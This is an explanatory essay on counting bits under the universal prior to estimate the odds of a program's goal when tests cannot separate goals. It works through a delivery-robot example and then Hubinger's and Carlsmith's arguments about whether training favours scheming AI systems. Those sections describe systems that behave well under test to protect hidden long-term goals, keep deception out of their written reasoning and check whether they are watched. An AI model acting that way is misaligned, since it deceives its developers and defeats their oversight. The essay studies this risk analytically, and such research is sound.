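# Counting bits to estimate how probable a program's goal is when tests cannot settle it

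## Why tests can leave a goal open, and what a bit measures

A program's goal is what the program steers towards. People usually infer it from behaviour, but they cannot do this when programs with different goals behave identically in every test. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of its shortest description, suggests estimating each program's probability by counting the bits needed to write it down and halving the probability for every extra bit. AI safety researchers have used this method to estimate how likely a trained system is to have a goal that its developers did not intend, and have reached opposite answers.

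Suppose a company buys a program that drives a delivery robot. Engineers test it in forty office buildings, and the robot takes its parcels to the right place every time. In all forty buildings, the robot's charging dock is beside the mailroom, so a program whose goal is "go to the dock" would pass every test, and so would a program whose goal is "go to the mailroom". In the forty-first building, the dock is in the basement and the mailroom is on the second floor, so the two programs would send the robot to different places. The engineers' records give no evidence about which of the two programs the company bought.

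### What a test compares

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent on a set of tests when they give the same output on every input in the set. The dock program and the mailroom program are equivalent on the forty buildings, but not once the building with the basement dock is added. Adding tests can separate programs that were equivalent but can never make separated programs equivalent again, so the natural response to an open question about goals is to test more widely.

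Varying the training examples often settles which goal a program learns. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger recalls an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a gold coin. During training the coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the program learned to head right instead of learning to get the coin. Hubinger points out that moving the coin around in training solves that problem. He also describes networks that learn to sort blue figures of one shape from red figures of another. He says that when the colours are swapped, the networks always go by colour, although a rule based on shape fits the training examples just as well. Something besides the examples must therefore determine which rule the networks learn. Machine learning researchers call it inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process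 to settle on some solutions that fit the data over others. A count of bits can serve as a guess about which solutions that tendency favours.

However many tests are run, the list is finite, so a programmer can always take a program that passes and add an exception for some input that is not on the list. The altered program also passes. Such exceptions look contrived, and counting bits is appealing partly because it measures the contrivance by the extra text the exception needs.

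Hubinger's own worry, scheming (also called deceptive alignment), is harder to set aside. A scheming system behaves as intended under test because doing so serves a different, longer-term goal. He describes such a system as "behaviorally indistinguishable during training" from one that has the intended goal. Adding a test does not help, because the system behaves as intended on that test too. When someone asked him about systems that continue to learn after release, he replied that one can treat everything before the first opportunity for a catastrophic action as training. If training is defined this way, the situation in which the two systems behave differently is outside the tests by definition.

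It is easy to confuse a program with the function it computes or the goal that an observer ascribes to it. The function pairs every possible input with an output, including inputs from buildings that nobody has visited. The program is a particular text, and many texts compute the same function, since a programmer can add instructions that do nothing without changing any output. Programs that share a goal can also work differently. One program might store a floor plan and a destination and work out a route, while another stores a list of turns for every possible building. Both might bring the robot to the dock every time, so "go to the dock" describes the behaviour of both, but only the program with the floor plan contains anything like a destination that an engineer could find and change. Some critics doubt that trained systems contain goals in a sense definite enough to count.

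The distinction between functions, programs and goals matters because the argument involves all three. Tests compare functions on only some of their inputs, and a length in bits describes a program, but people want a conclusion about a goal.

### Bits, and codes that mark their own endings

A bit here means one halving of probability. An event of probability p has −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/8 is three bits, 1/3 is about 1.58 bits and 1/4,096 is twelve bits. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add, and a three-bit event and an independent four-bit event have seven bits together.

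"Bit" also has an everyday meaning, a single 0 or 1 in a file. The method depends on joining the two meanings, so that a program twelve binary digits long counts as an event that carries twelve bits. Giving every binary string of length n the weight 2⁻ⁿ doesn't work, because probabilities can't total more than 1. The two strings of length one have weight 1/2 each, which already adds up to 1. The four strings of length two, at 1/4 each, add another 1, as does every greater length, so the total is infinite. Ray Solomonoff, the American researcher who first proposed the scheme in a 1960 report, ran into this problem. Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* that he patched it at first with an extra factor that shrank the weights of longer strings.

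The lasting fix is to allow fewer strings. In a prefix-free code, no code word is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is an example. A reader can split the stream 110010 in only one way, into 110, 0 and 10, without commas or spaces, because each word itself is enough to tell where it ends. The four words have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The set 0, 1, 01 is not prefix-free. A reader who sees 01 cannot tell whether it is one word or two, and the weights add up to 1.25.

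That the weights of a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1 is Kraft's inequality. For code words of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and so on:

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + 2^(−ℓ₃) + … ≤ 1

The proof uses infinite sequences of fair coin flips, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. A fraction 2^(−ℓ) of them begin with a given code word of length ℓ. No sequence can begin with two different code words, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The sets of sequences for different code words therefore do not overlap, so their fractions add up to at most 1.

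Conversely, whenever a list of lengths satisfies the inequality, a prefix-free code with those lengths exists. Given any probability distribution, one can build a code that uses −log₂ p digits, rounded up, for an outcome of probability p. Prefix-free codes and distributions therefore correspond. Sterkenburg (2026) concludes from this in *Solomonoff Induction* that calling something simple is relative to a choice of description lengths, just as calling it probable is relative to a choice of distribution. On this view, someone who says that a goal is probable because it is short has chosen a distribution by choosing a language.

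### The length of the shortest program

The description of a thing has a definite length only once the language is fixed, and algorithmic information theory uses programs as descriptions. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a single algorithm. A universal Turing machine, as Sterkenburg explains in his doctoral thesis, corresponds to an ordinary all-purpose computer, which can carry out any algorithm given the right program. The reference machine is the universal computer or programming language chosen for the measurement, and the lengths depend on that choice. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce x.

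Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, illustrate the idea with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce that string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, the same as for any other string of a hundred binary digits. Yet anyone who saw it would suspect a simple mechanism. Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes this string from a typical one, because a very short program can print a hundred 1s, while a typical string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ binary programs shorter than 90 bits but 2¹⁰⁰ strings of a hundred binary digits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can have a program that short.

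Solomonoff, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and it came to be named after Kolmogorov. Solomonoff was first, but he was looking for a theory of inductive reasoning, and Gács and Vitányi note that complexity was only an auxiliary quantity for him.

No procedure computes K(x) in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints x, one would have to know what all the shorter programs do, including those that have run for a very long time without printing anything. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program will ever stop. The length of any known program that prints x is therefore only an upper bound on K(x), which makes it hard to compare goals. If someone writes the dock program in 12 bits and the mailroom program in 15, both figures are upper bounds, and the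 difference between them may be larger or smaller than the true difference. A better programmer might write the mailroom program in 11 bits, making it shorter than the 12-bit dock program.

### Coin flips on the input tape

Solomonoff wanted a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before any data come in, which Bayesian reasoning needs but does not supply. In the 1960 report he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2⁻ⁿ if its shortest binary description has n digits. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, presented four models of induction, one of which assigns a sequence's prior probability using the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine output it. He conceded in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the framework a rigorous basis at the start of the 1970s, and textbooks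 now give a tidied version of the derivation.

A reference machine reads its input tape one binary digit at a time, moving only forwards. The tape has no end marker, and the machine reads only as far as the program requires, so no complete program is the beginning of another. Such a set of programs is called prefix-free. If a fair coin flip fills each square of the tape, each square has a 1/2 chance of matching the corresponding digit of a given program, so the tape begins with a given program n digits long with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This probability is the program's weight. No tape can begin with two different programs, so the weights of different programs can be added, and by Kraft's inequality their sum is at most 1.

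A fair coin is more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one because the short program fixes fewer squares of the tape. The first twenty squares can be filled in 1,048,576 equally likely ways. A given 20-bit program matches one of them. A given 15-bit program matches 32, since the last five squares can hold anything, and a given 12-bit program matches 256. Gács and Vitányi see this as a revival of Laplace's principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Here the rule gives equal weight to all descriptions of the same length.

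The universal prior of an output is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that output x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. Hutter and colleagues connect the formula with two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and the sum does keep them, since every program has some weight. Occam's razor advises preferring the simplest, and the weights do that too. The shortest program contributes the largest term, 2^(−K(x)), and a theorem of Levin's shows that −log₂ m(x) differs from K(x) by no more than a constant. This is the usual licence for looking only at the shortest program. The constant does not grow with x, but for a comparison of a few short programs it need not be small either: a constant of ten bits would permit a factor of about a thousand.

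The prior's weights for all outputs add up to less than 1 because some tapes make the machine run for ever without an output. Solomonoff disliked this and argued with Levin for years in favour of rescaling the weights. The choice doesn't matter when comparing a fixed list of programs, because rescaling multiplies all their weights by the same number and so leaves the ratios unchanged.

### Why the tests cancel

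Bayes' rule says how a prior changes when data arrive. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior and P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability that the data would have if the hypothesis were true. The denominator P(D) is the same for every hypothesis and drops out when one divides one posterior by another. That leaves the rule in its odds form:

posterior odds of A against B = (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B) × prior odds of A against B

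Solomonoff's 2008 paper *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* applied the same idea to questions and answers. Each candidate rule starts with a weight of roughly 2 to the power of minus its length, and we multiply that weight by the probability the rule gives to each answer observed so far. In the robot's case, the question is a floor plan and the answer is where the robot ends up.

A program that always gives the same output for the same input has likelihood 1 if it produces every result the engineers recorded, and likelihood 0 if it gets any of them wrong. The dock program and the mailroom program both have likelihood 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the dock program is a bits long and the mailroom program is b bits long, the odds of dock against mailroom are 2⁻ᵃ / 2⁻ᵇ = 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ, which depends only on the difference in length. The same is true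 of programs that involve chance, provided that they give the same probabilities to the same outputs on every test.

The odds between these two are the same after forty tests, four thousand or none. The tests rule out every program that would have sent the robot to the roof, which raises each remaining program's share of the probability but doesn't change the odds between them. Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Colin Howson, holds that a Bayesian method puts the assumptions behind an inductive inference in one place, the prior. When two programs behave identically and tests are the only evidence, the prior alone sets the odds between them. Other kinds of evidence can change those odds. An engineer who opens the source code and finds the coordinates of the mailroom, for example, has data that the two hypotheses predict with different probabilities.

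The universal prior comes with a strong guarantee, but that guarantee does not fill the gap left by tests. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with a partial solution to the old problem of finding a valid prior, because the single universal distribution can replace any computable one and yield almost the same predictions. Solomonoff proved a bound for the question-and-answer setting. If a rule that takes k bits to describe generated the answers, the expected squared differences between the universal predictions and the rule's probabilities, summed over every symbol of every answer, total less than k ln 2. For a 15-bit rule, that is about 10.4, however many questions follow.

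The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose the robot really runs the mailroom program. In the forty test buildings, the dock hypothesis predicts the same destinations as the mailroom program, so relying on it causes no error. All the error can occur in the forty-first building, where a predictor that favours the dock is confidently wrong. Such a predictor would correct itself quickly over a long run of varied buildings, but the theorem offers little assurance to anyone who has to decide before the first of them.

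### Three goals and their percentages

Suppose the programs that pass all forty tests correspond to three goals: go to the dock, go to the mailroom, and go to the mailroom on weekdays but the dock at weekends. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these goals have invented lengths of 12, 15 and 20 bits respectively.

| Goal | Length | Prior weight | Relative weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
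| Dock | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 256 | 88.6% |
| Mailroom | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 32 | 11.1% |
| Mailroom on weekdays, dock at weekends | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 0.3% |

Multiplying the prior weights by 2²⁰ gives relative weights of 256, 32 and 1, which are also the numbers of ways to fill the rest of a twenty-square tape. They add up to 289, so each program's share is its relative weight divided by 289. The dock program is three bits shorter than the mailroom program, so it is favored by odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. A program that could really steer a robot would be far longer than 20 bits, but any length the three programs have in common, such as 50,000 additional bits of the same navigation code, doesn't change their shares.

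Small changes in the bit count have large effects on the probabilities. If a better programmer writes the mailroom goal in 12 bits instead of 15, the dock and the mailroom tie at 49.9% each. Adding a candidate also changes the percentages. Suppose someone thinks of another goal that passes every test, such as "go to the nearest room with a parcel shelf", and its program takes 13 bits. The new goal has a relative weight of 128 and gets 30.7% of the total probability. The dock drops to 61.4%, although its odds against the mailroom are still 8 to 1. The odds between two goals are therefore more reliable than the percentage for any one goal, which is correct only if the list is complete.

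A test can change the odds between goals if the robot would act differently under each one. Suppose the engineers take the robot to the building with the basement dock on a Tuesday, and it goes to the mailroom. The dock program now has a likelihood of 0. The odds between the other two programs remain 32 to 1, which gives the plain mailroom goal a probability of 97.0% and the one with the weekend exception 3.0%. This single visit has overturned odds of 8 to 1 that forty earlier visits left unchanged. A second visit on a Saturday would decide between the remaining two goals.

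The difficult cases are those in which nobody can arrange that visit beforehand. Then we have only the figures of 88.6%, 11.1% and 0.3%, and the same arithmetic would turn any three lengths into percentages. Whether these percentages can be called probabilities depends on where the lengths came from and whether the process that produced the program has anything in common with a coin and a tape.

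## How the bits of a goal are counted

The lengths of the robot's goals were invented. Nobody can supply real lengths for the goals of a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. But only differences in length affect the odds, so an analyst can ignore whatever the programs being compared have in common. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger ignores almost everything except the goal.

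### Splitting the program into three parts

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. He then imagines that this code has three parts:

total length = length of world model + length of optimisation procedure + length of goal

The world model is the program's stored knowledge of how things are and how they respond to actions. The optimisation procedure searches for actions that lead to the goal. In the delivery robot, the world model would be the floor plan, the optimisation procedure would be the route finder, and the goal would be the destination. A program built like this has a goal slot, a separate part that holds the goal and could change while the rest stays the same.

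If every candidate has the same world model and the same optimisation procedure, those two lengths cancel. Hubinger's reason for thinking that they do is an assumption about training. He supposes that the tasks are so hard and varied that no system can do well on them without understanding both the world and what its developers want. A scheming system and an honest one then need equally good knowledge and equally good planning, so any difference in length has to come from the goal slot:

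length of A − length of B = length of A's goal − length of B's goal

Hubinger thinks conclusions drawn from this picture will generalise, though he doesn't claim that real systems will divide up this neatly. He also assumes, for this part of the talk, that training arrives at roughly the same simple solution whatever route it takes. For the case where the solution depends on the route, he compares the routes, and program length matters little.

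### Three ways to fill the goal slot

The goal slot could contain the intended goal, written out in full. Hubinger calls such a system internally aligned. It could instead contain a pointer, which is a short reference to a concept already stored in the world model. The system then works out what its developers intend and does it, which Hubinger calls corrigible alignment. Or the slot could contain an unrelated long-term goal, such as maximizing the number of gold coins in the far future. A system that has such a goal and understands its training will scheme, and Hubinger calls it deceptively aligned.

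| Contents of the goal slot | Hubinger's name | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal in full | Internally aligned | The full complexity of the training objective |
| A pointer to the intended goal | Corrigibly aligned | The simplest reference that picks out the right thing in every case |
| Any long-term goal | Deceptively aligned | The simplest thing a system could pursue over the long term |

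Hubinger thinks a correct pointer is hard to specify, even though a pointer seems to need few bits. He compares it to a duck's rule that the first thing it sees is its mother. The rule is short and usually works, but it fails for a duck raised by people. Likewise, a system that should do what its developers want might instead point to whatever a certain person says, whatever the head of the company says, or whatever is in a certain computer's memory. These references agree most of the time, and ruling out the wrong ones takes extra bits.

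A long-term goal doesn't need bits to describe what the developers want, because almost any such goal gives the system a reason to behave well in training. Hubinger concludes that the number of bits needed for the scheming goal is essentially fixed, while the number needed for the other two grows with the complexity of the training objective. As developers train for more complex objectives, the scheming goal should eventually become the shortest of the three.

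Some invented figures illustrate how the favoured program depends on the developers' goal. Suppose the simplest long-term goal takes 30 bits. If the developers' goal takes 20 bits to write out, the honest program is 10 bits shorter than the scheming one and is favoured by 1,024 to 1. If their goal takes 300 bits to write out and 60 bits to point at, the scheming program is 30 bits shorter than the next shortest and is favoured by about a billion to one. Hubinger compares only the shortest program in each class, as an approximation to summing the probabilities of all the programs in that class.

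*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger wrote with others, gives a more exact condition. It counts only the bits needed to specify the goal given a good world model, and scheming beats the pointer only if the pointer takes many more bits than a very simple long-term goal. Some objectives fail this condition, such as predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, which a language model learns to do in its first stage of training. Almost all the difficulty lies in modelling the world that produced the text, and once a system can do that, "minimise prediction errors" adds very few bits. Hubinger and his co-authors judge this goal about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. They think "satisfy human preferences" takes far more bits, because the goal slot has to specify how to compute human preferences from basic facts about the world.

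Even the prediction goal needs extra bits, because a predictor must have some notion of where its data come from, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls a camera. The camera might be whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, and the predictor also has to extend that notion to odd cases, such as a future in which no people are left to collect the data. A scheming system needs a camera too. If its goal is to maximise paperclips, it needs a way to track how many there are. A scheming goal therefore also needs some bits for its camera, and developers might narrow the gap in bits between the two goals by collecting their data in as simple a way as possible.

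### Ten bits or ten thousand

Hubinger is confident about which goal is shorter but doesn't say by how many bits. He describes developers as some number of bits "underwater" and contrasts 10 bits with 10,000. By the halving rule, 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of scheming, and 10,000 bits means odds more than three thousand digits long. He suggests that developers could perhaps make up 10 bits with something as modest as ensembling, which means training several models and combining them, but might have to redesign their training process altogether to make up 10,000.

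Hubinger also estimates the value of one safeguard, in which developers have a system write out its reasoning and train it not to reason deceptively there. He guesses that this gains about two bits, because a slightly more complicated scheming system can keep the deception out of its written reasoning. Two bits would reduce odds of 1,024 to 1 to 256 to 1, which is useful, but would make no practical difference to a deficit of 10,000 bits. When a reader asked how much pressure against deception would be enough, he replied that a gap of only one or two bits would surprise him for almost any training setup. That intuition concerns only the low end of the range and leaves the rest open.

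### What a concept costs once the system has it

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to put limits on the gap. He mostly counts parameters instead of lines of code, because the length of rewritten code depends on the programming language. A network has a fixed number of parameters, and whatever it learns has to fit into them.

Suppose the developers want a system to be honest. Carlsmith takes a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Ten billion parameters shared among 10,000 concepts is a million each, so honesty takes about a million parameters at most. If the simplest scheming goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal slot would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. He considers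 this estimate conservative, and notes that an unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words. With that many concepts, honesty would take about 20,000 parameters at most.

At one bit per parameter, even a millionth of a trillion-parameter model is a million bits, which the universal prior would convert into odds with about 300,000 digits. So the bound alone does little to help the honest system against an argument that halves the probability for every bit.

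More importantly, Carlsmith argues that a scheming system also needs the concept of honesty. It passes its tests by working out what its developers reward, so it has to represent honesty, helpfulness and reward just as an honest system does. The million parameters appear in both programs and cancel, as the floor plan did for the robot. That leaves the conditional description length, which is the number of extra bits needed to turn a concept the system already has into a goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the same measure, but Carlsmith thinks the number of extra bits is probably extremely small. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic that values the imperfect and impermanent. Wabi-sabi may well be harder to learn, but it is much less obvious that someone who has learned both concepts needs more mental machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

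This reply works only if the world model already contains the concept. A world model might instead contain little more than the laws of physics, leaving the system to derive everything else as it runs. A goal slot that referred to honesty would then need instructions for identifying honesty from physical facts, and those instructions could be long. A scheming system would also have to work out what its developers mean by honesty, but it would do so while planning, so its goal slot could still be short. Language models make it more plausible that the world model already contains the concept, because the text they learn from is already organized into human concepts. Carlsmith cites GPT-4, which seems to represent a great many complex human concepts.

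### The odds hidden in a pointer

If every pointer amounts to "go for that", it isn't clear why some pointers should be longer than others. Carlsmith sketches one way they could be, though he doubts that anyone should rely on it. In his sketch, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, with the simplest first. Pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is entry 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is entry 125,355. Larger numbers take more digits to write, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is longer.

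If entry n takes about log₂ n bits, pleasure (entry 15) takes 3.9 bits and wabi-sabi (entry 125,355) takes 16.9. The difference is 13 bits, so the universal prior favours pleasure by about 8,400 to 1. If the program instead copied each concept into the goal slot, wabi-sabi would take 9,977 more parameters than pleasure, or 9,977 more bits at one bit per parameter. The same pair of goals therefore gives differences close to both the 10 and the 10,000 bits that Hubinger contrasts, so a difference of either size could reflect how the program stores its goal more than what the goal is.

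Even the 13 bits depend on how the database encodes its addresses. Seventeen binary digits can number 131,072 entries, so the database could give every entry a 17-digit address, making the two pointers equally long. Addresses of varying length need a prefix-free code. One standard code writes the entry's number in binary and puts zeros in front, one fewer than the number has digits. Entry 15 is 1111 in binary, so its address becomes 0001111.

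| How the database writes an address | Entry 15 | Entry 125,355 | Odds in favour of entry 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 digits | 17 bits | 17 bits | Even |
| About log₂ n bits | 3.9 bits | 16.9 bits | 8,400 to 1 |
| Zeros first, then the number | 7 bits | 33 bits | 67 million to 1 |

Carlsmith himself raises a related objection. The database argument relies on a specific account of how networks store and look up concepts, and it leaves unexplained why a concept that takes few parameters to store should also be easy to point at.

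He thinks the argument is stronger if it ignores the complexity of concepts and compares only the bits needed to point to them. Scheming then has an advantage because many different goals could motivate it. In his example, the intended goal is entry 12,634, and the reward that the system receives in training is entry 35,364. If any goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred entries, it has a shorter pointer than either. At log₂ n bits for entry n, the pointer to a scheming goal at entry 100 is 7 bits shorter than the pointer to the intended goal, which gives odds of 126 to 1, and 8.5 bits shorter than the pointer to reward, which gives odds of 354 to 1. These odds are large, but the differences are far closer to 10 bits than to 10,000.

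Nobody knows the real addresses, so Carlsmith estimates the most bits a scheming goal could save. He supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, that could become goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so a reasonably efficient encoding would use about 50 bits per address on average. If the simplest honest goal has an address of average length, a scheming goal can save at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 of the model's trillion parameters, or one twenty-billionth of its capacity.

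This ceiling applies to an average, and an unusually obscure honest goal could need more bits. The scheming goal can save the full 50 bits only if its own address has almost no length. If that address were a single digit, it would use up half the total weight Kraft's inequality allows. The other addresses would then have to average about 51 digits, a gap of 50. Fifty bits is therefore a generous allowance for scheming, given Carlsmith's assumptions. Under the universal prior, though, 50 bits is a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which would leave the honest program with less than one chance in a quadrillion.

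### When fifty bits matter

Which figure is relevant, one twenty-billionth or 10¹⁵, depends on how training selects a network. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve the network's score on some of the training examples. Carlsmith calls this score reward. The method certainly selects for reward, but it is less clear whether, or how strongly, it also selects for short descriptions.

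Carlsmith distinguishes two ways in which length could matter. First, training could prefer the shorter of two programs even when they earn the same reward. Hubinger's argument, as Carlsmith understands it, takes this form, with training selecting a model in proportion to its simplicity. If each extra bit halves the probability, a 50-bit advantage is decisive, but Carlsmith doesn't take this assumption for granted. Second, length could matter only through reward, because a shorter goal leaves more parameters free for other work. Fifty spare parameters in a trillion seem unlikely to improve a network's score noticeably.

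A tiny improvement in reward could still be decisive if training always found the network with the highest reward. Carlsmith therefore asks how much "slack" training has, meaning how far a network can fall short of the best possible reward and still be the one that emerges. With a lot of slack, he says, such small differences could easily matter less than the noise from other choices, such as how early the developers stop training.

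The disagreement is about how quickly probability falls as length increases. If the probability halves with each additional binary digit, a goal 50 digits shorter than another is about 10¹⁵ times as probable. If it halves every 50 digits, the shorter goal is twice as probable, and if it halves every 5,000 digits, the shorter goal is only about 1.007 times as probable. Counting digits cannot establish which rate is right. The universal prior uses one halving per digit because it assumes that coin flips write the program onto a tape, but networks are not trained that way.

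Hubinger told Carlsmith that there are two ways to view the same question, if the constants are right: selecting for reward while holding the other preferences fixed, or selecting by those preferences while holding performance fixed. Carlsmith wasn't convinced that this makes the distinction unimportant. He imagines a buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood tastes. Carlsmith would look at the prices to predict which house the buyer chose.

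Carlsmith also gives an example of how quickly selection can overcome long odds. Suppose that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of remaining goals. Overcoming those odds then takes only 100 extra steps, in a training run that might have more than a million. But this works only if something makes the steps favour the honest goal. If the honest and scheming systems behave identically in training, reward favours neither, just as the forty visits favoured neither goal in the robot's case. Selection then has to depend on some other difference between the systems, and Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra thinking that scheming requires.

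### Whether the rest of the program costs the same

That extra thinking also gives a reason to doubt Hubinger's assumption that only the goals differ in length. A scheming system has to work out from its long-term goal that it should behave well for now, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning may need its own weights as well as running time. If so, the scheming program's optimisation procedure is longer than the honest program's, and the count should include the difference.

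An audience member put a similar objection to Hubinger, who answered that a scheming system has to do more computation but doesn't need a longer program. A general planner that can work out that a traveller needs a ticket before boarding a train can also work out that a schemer should behave well in training. It needs no extra code in the weights, which are the stored program, to make the second inference. That inference exists only in the activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it runs.

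This answer is convincing for a system with a truly general planner. It is weaker for what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness, in which a system's competence comes from a jumble of habits and rules of thumb. In such a system, each new kind of reasoning might need its own weights. The system could avoid repeating the reasoning by storing its conclusion, "do well in training". But Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion may take up the same kind of space as a goal, so the system would save computation but need a longer program.

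The assumption that the other parts of the two programs are equally long has to be far more accurate when the gap between the goals is small. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats differences in how systems compute their outputs as minor compared with differences between their cameras, which is reasonable if the goals differ by thousands of bits. If they differ by 50 bits, the other parts have to match to within 50 bits, which is about six characters of ordinary program text at 8 bits per character. A 13-bit gap is less than two characters. Even in a much more compact language, a routine for checking whether anyone is watching could easily take more bits than that. An honest system might also need extra code, for instance to interpret unclear instructions, so the omitted parts could change the result in either direction.

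One reader's comment under *How likely is deceptive alignment?* raises another objection to the assumption. The reader argued that a scheming system needs some reference to the training objective to plan for good results in training. If that reference makes the program longer, then scheming takes extra bits that Hubinger left out. If the world model supplies the reference without adding length, an honest system can use it as its goal, and that goal should then take about as few bits as the scheming one. This is a strong objection if the system stores the reference. Hubinger can still reply that a scheming system builds the reference while it runs, and the dispute then returns to whether the world model holds concepts or derives them.

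The reader also doubted that making a goal long-term is simple. The system needs some conception of the long term, and many goals that are useful in training, such as starting to wrap up the work, make sense only in relation to the end of a task. If "over the long term" takes another ten bits to specify, every scheming goal becomes ten bits longer, and the advantage of 7 bits at entry 100 becomes a disadvantage of 3.

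### The prediction that a system would maximise hydrogen

The argument also implies that if training selects very strongly for short goals, and the path training takes doesn't affect the result, a scheming system should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever it was trained to do. Carlsmith's example is "maximize hydrogen". He doesn't claim that this is the simplest goal, but if it were, a system trained only to collect gold coins would come to value hydrogen.

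Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. Most accounts of scheming describe a system whose goal resembles something from its training, such as getting gold things over all time. Human goals are also recognisably connected to the reproductive success that evolution selected for. He adds that the outcome of evolution probably depended heavily on the path it took, so the human case isn't a clean test of the prediction. A later commenter on Hubinger's talk raised a similar doubt about the path, saying that AI systems now seem likely to start from a distorted version of human tendencies, absorbed from internet text, which further training then modifies.

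A defender of the simplicity argument could answer that whatever is prominent in training ends up taking fewer bits to specify. "Threat" seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more to their ancestors. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but points out that it would also help honest goals, since the intended goal and the reward are especially prominent in training. Suppose that in the database a scheming goal sits at entry 10 and the intended goal at entry 12,634, a gap of 10.3 bits. If training moves the intended goal up to entry 60, the gap shrinks to 2.6 bits, so the scheming goal could still win but would be favored by only 6 to 1.

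Strong selection for simplicity also undermines one of the main motives for scheming. On the usual account, a system behaves well in training so that training will not change its goal. Suppose that it currently values gold coins and knows that training will keep replacing its goal with simpler ones until it values only hydrogen. Good behaviour will not preserve its current goal, so it may have no reason to start scheming. In discussion with Carlsmith, Hubinger responded that the system could reason about what kind of system it should be. There is some chance, he argued, that it already has the goal that training favours most, in which case it should make sure to perform well. Carlsmith replied that a system which can tell that its goal is not the simplest has no obvious reason to believe in that chance.

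## Counting functions, counting programs and counting goals

So far we have compared single goals, such as the shortest scheming goal and the shortest honest one. But many people expect scheming because so many goals could lead to it. If most of the goals that pass the tests are wrong, a system that passes seems likely to have a wrong one. Carlsmith thinks some version of this counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for scheming that he knows of.

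The estimated chance of a wrong goal depends on what one counts. If the delivery robot's engineers wanted it to go to the mailroom, two of the three goals that passed their tests were wrong, so counting goals gives a 67% chance of a wrong one. Counting bits gives 88.9%, nearly all of it from the short goal of going to the dock.

### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith imagines a system that earns reward in training by collecting gold coins during an episode, which is the stretch of activity that each score covers. His strict counting argument has four steps:

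1. To score well without scheming, a system needs a fairly specific goal. It has to value gold coins in the episode, or something that goes along with them very closely, or the reward itself.
2. To score well by scheming, a system can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. This assumes that scheming is a good way to pursue such goals.
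3. So more schemers than non-schemers score well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably select a schemer.

People choose how to arrange car parts, so a working car isn't unlikely even though very few of the possible arrangements are cars. A cruder counting argument would ignore this kind of selection. Carlsmith's version allows for some of it by counting only systems that score well, and the claim is that schemers are the majority even among those.

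He doubts the inference from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer". The most natural way to justify it is to assume that every system that scores well is equally likely to emerge. Someone could also say that training favours some systems but nobody knows which, so each is equally likely to be favoured. Both arguments spread the probability evenly over individual systems, so schemers get most of it.

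But training might favour one kind of system as a whole. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food he prefers. The probability that he ate Chinese is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if the two cuisines are. Carlsmith is tempted to move towards 50%, but he thinks the number of restaurants still matters, because a cuisine with more restaurants has more variation in quality.

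It is also unclear what "more" means here. Carlsmith concedes that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems infinite. The argument therefore needs a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets, and he uses "count" loosely to mean one. The universal prior is one such measure. Another would count the possible settings of a network's parameters, which are finite in number on any real computer.

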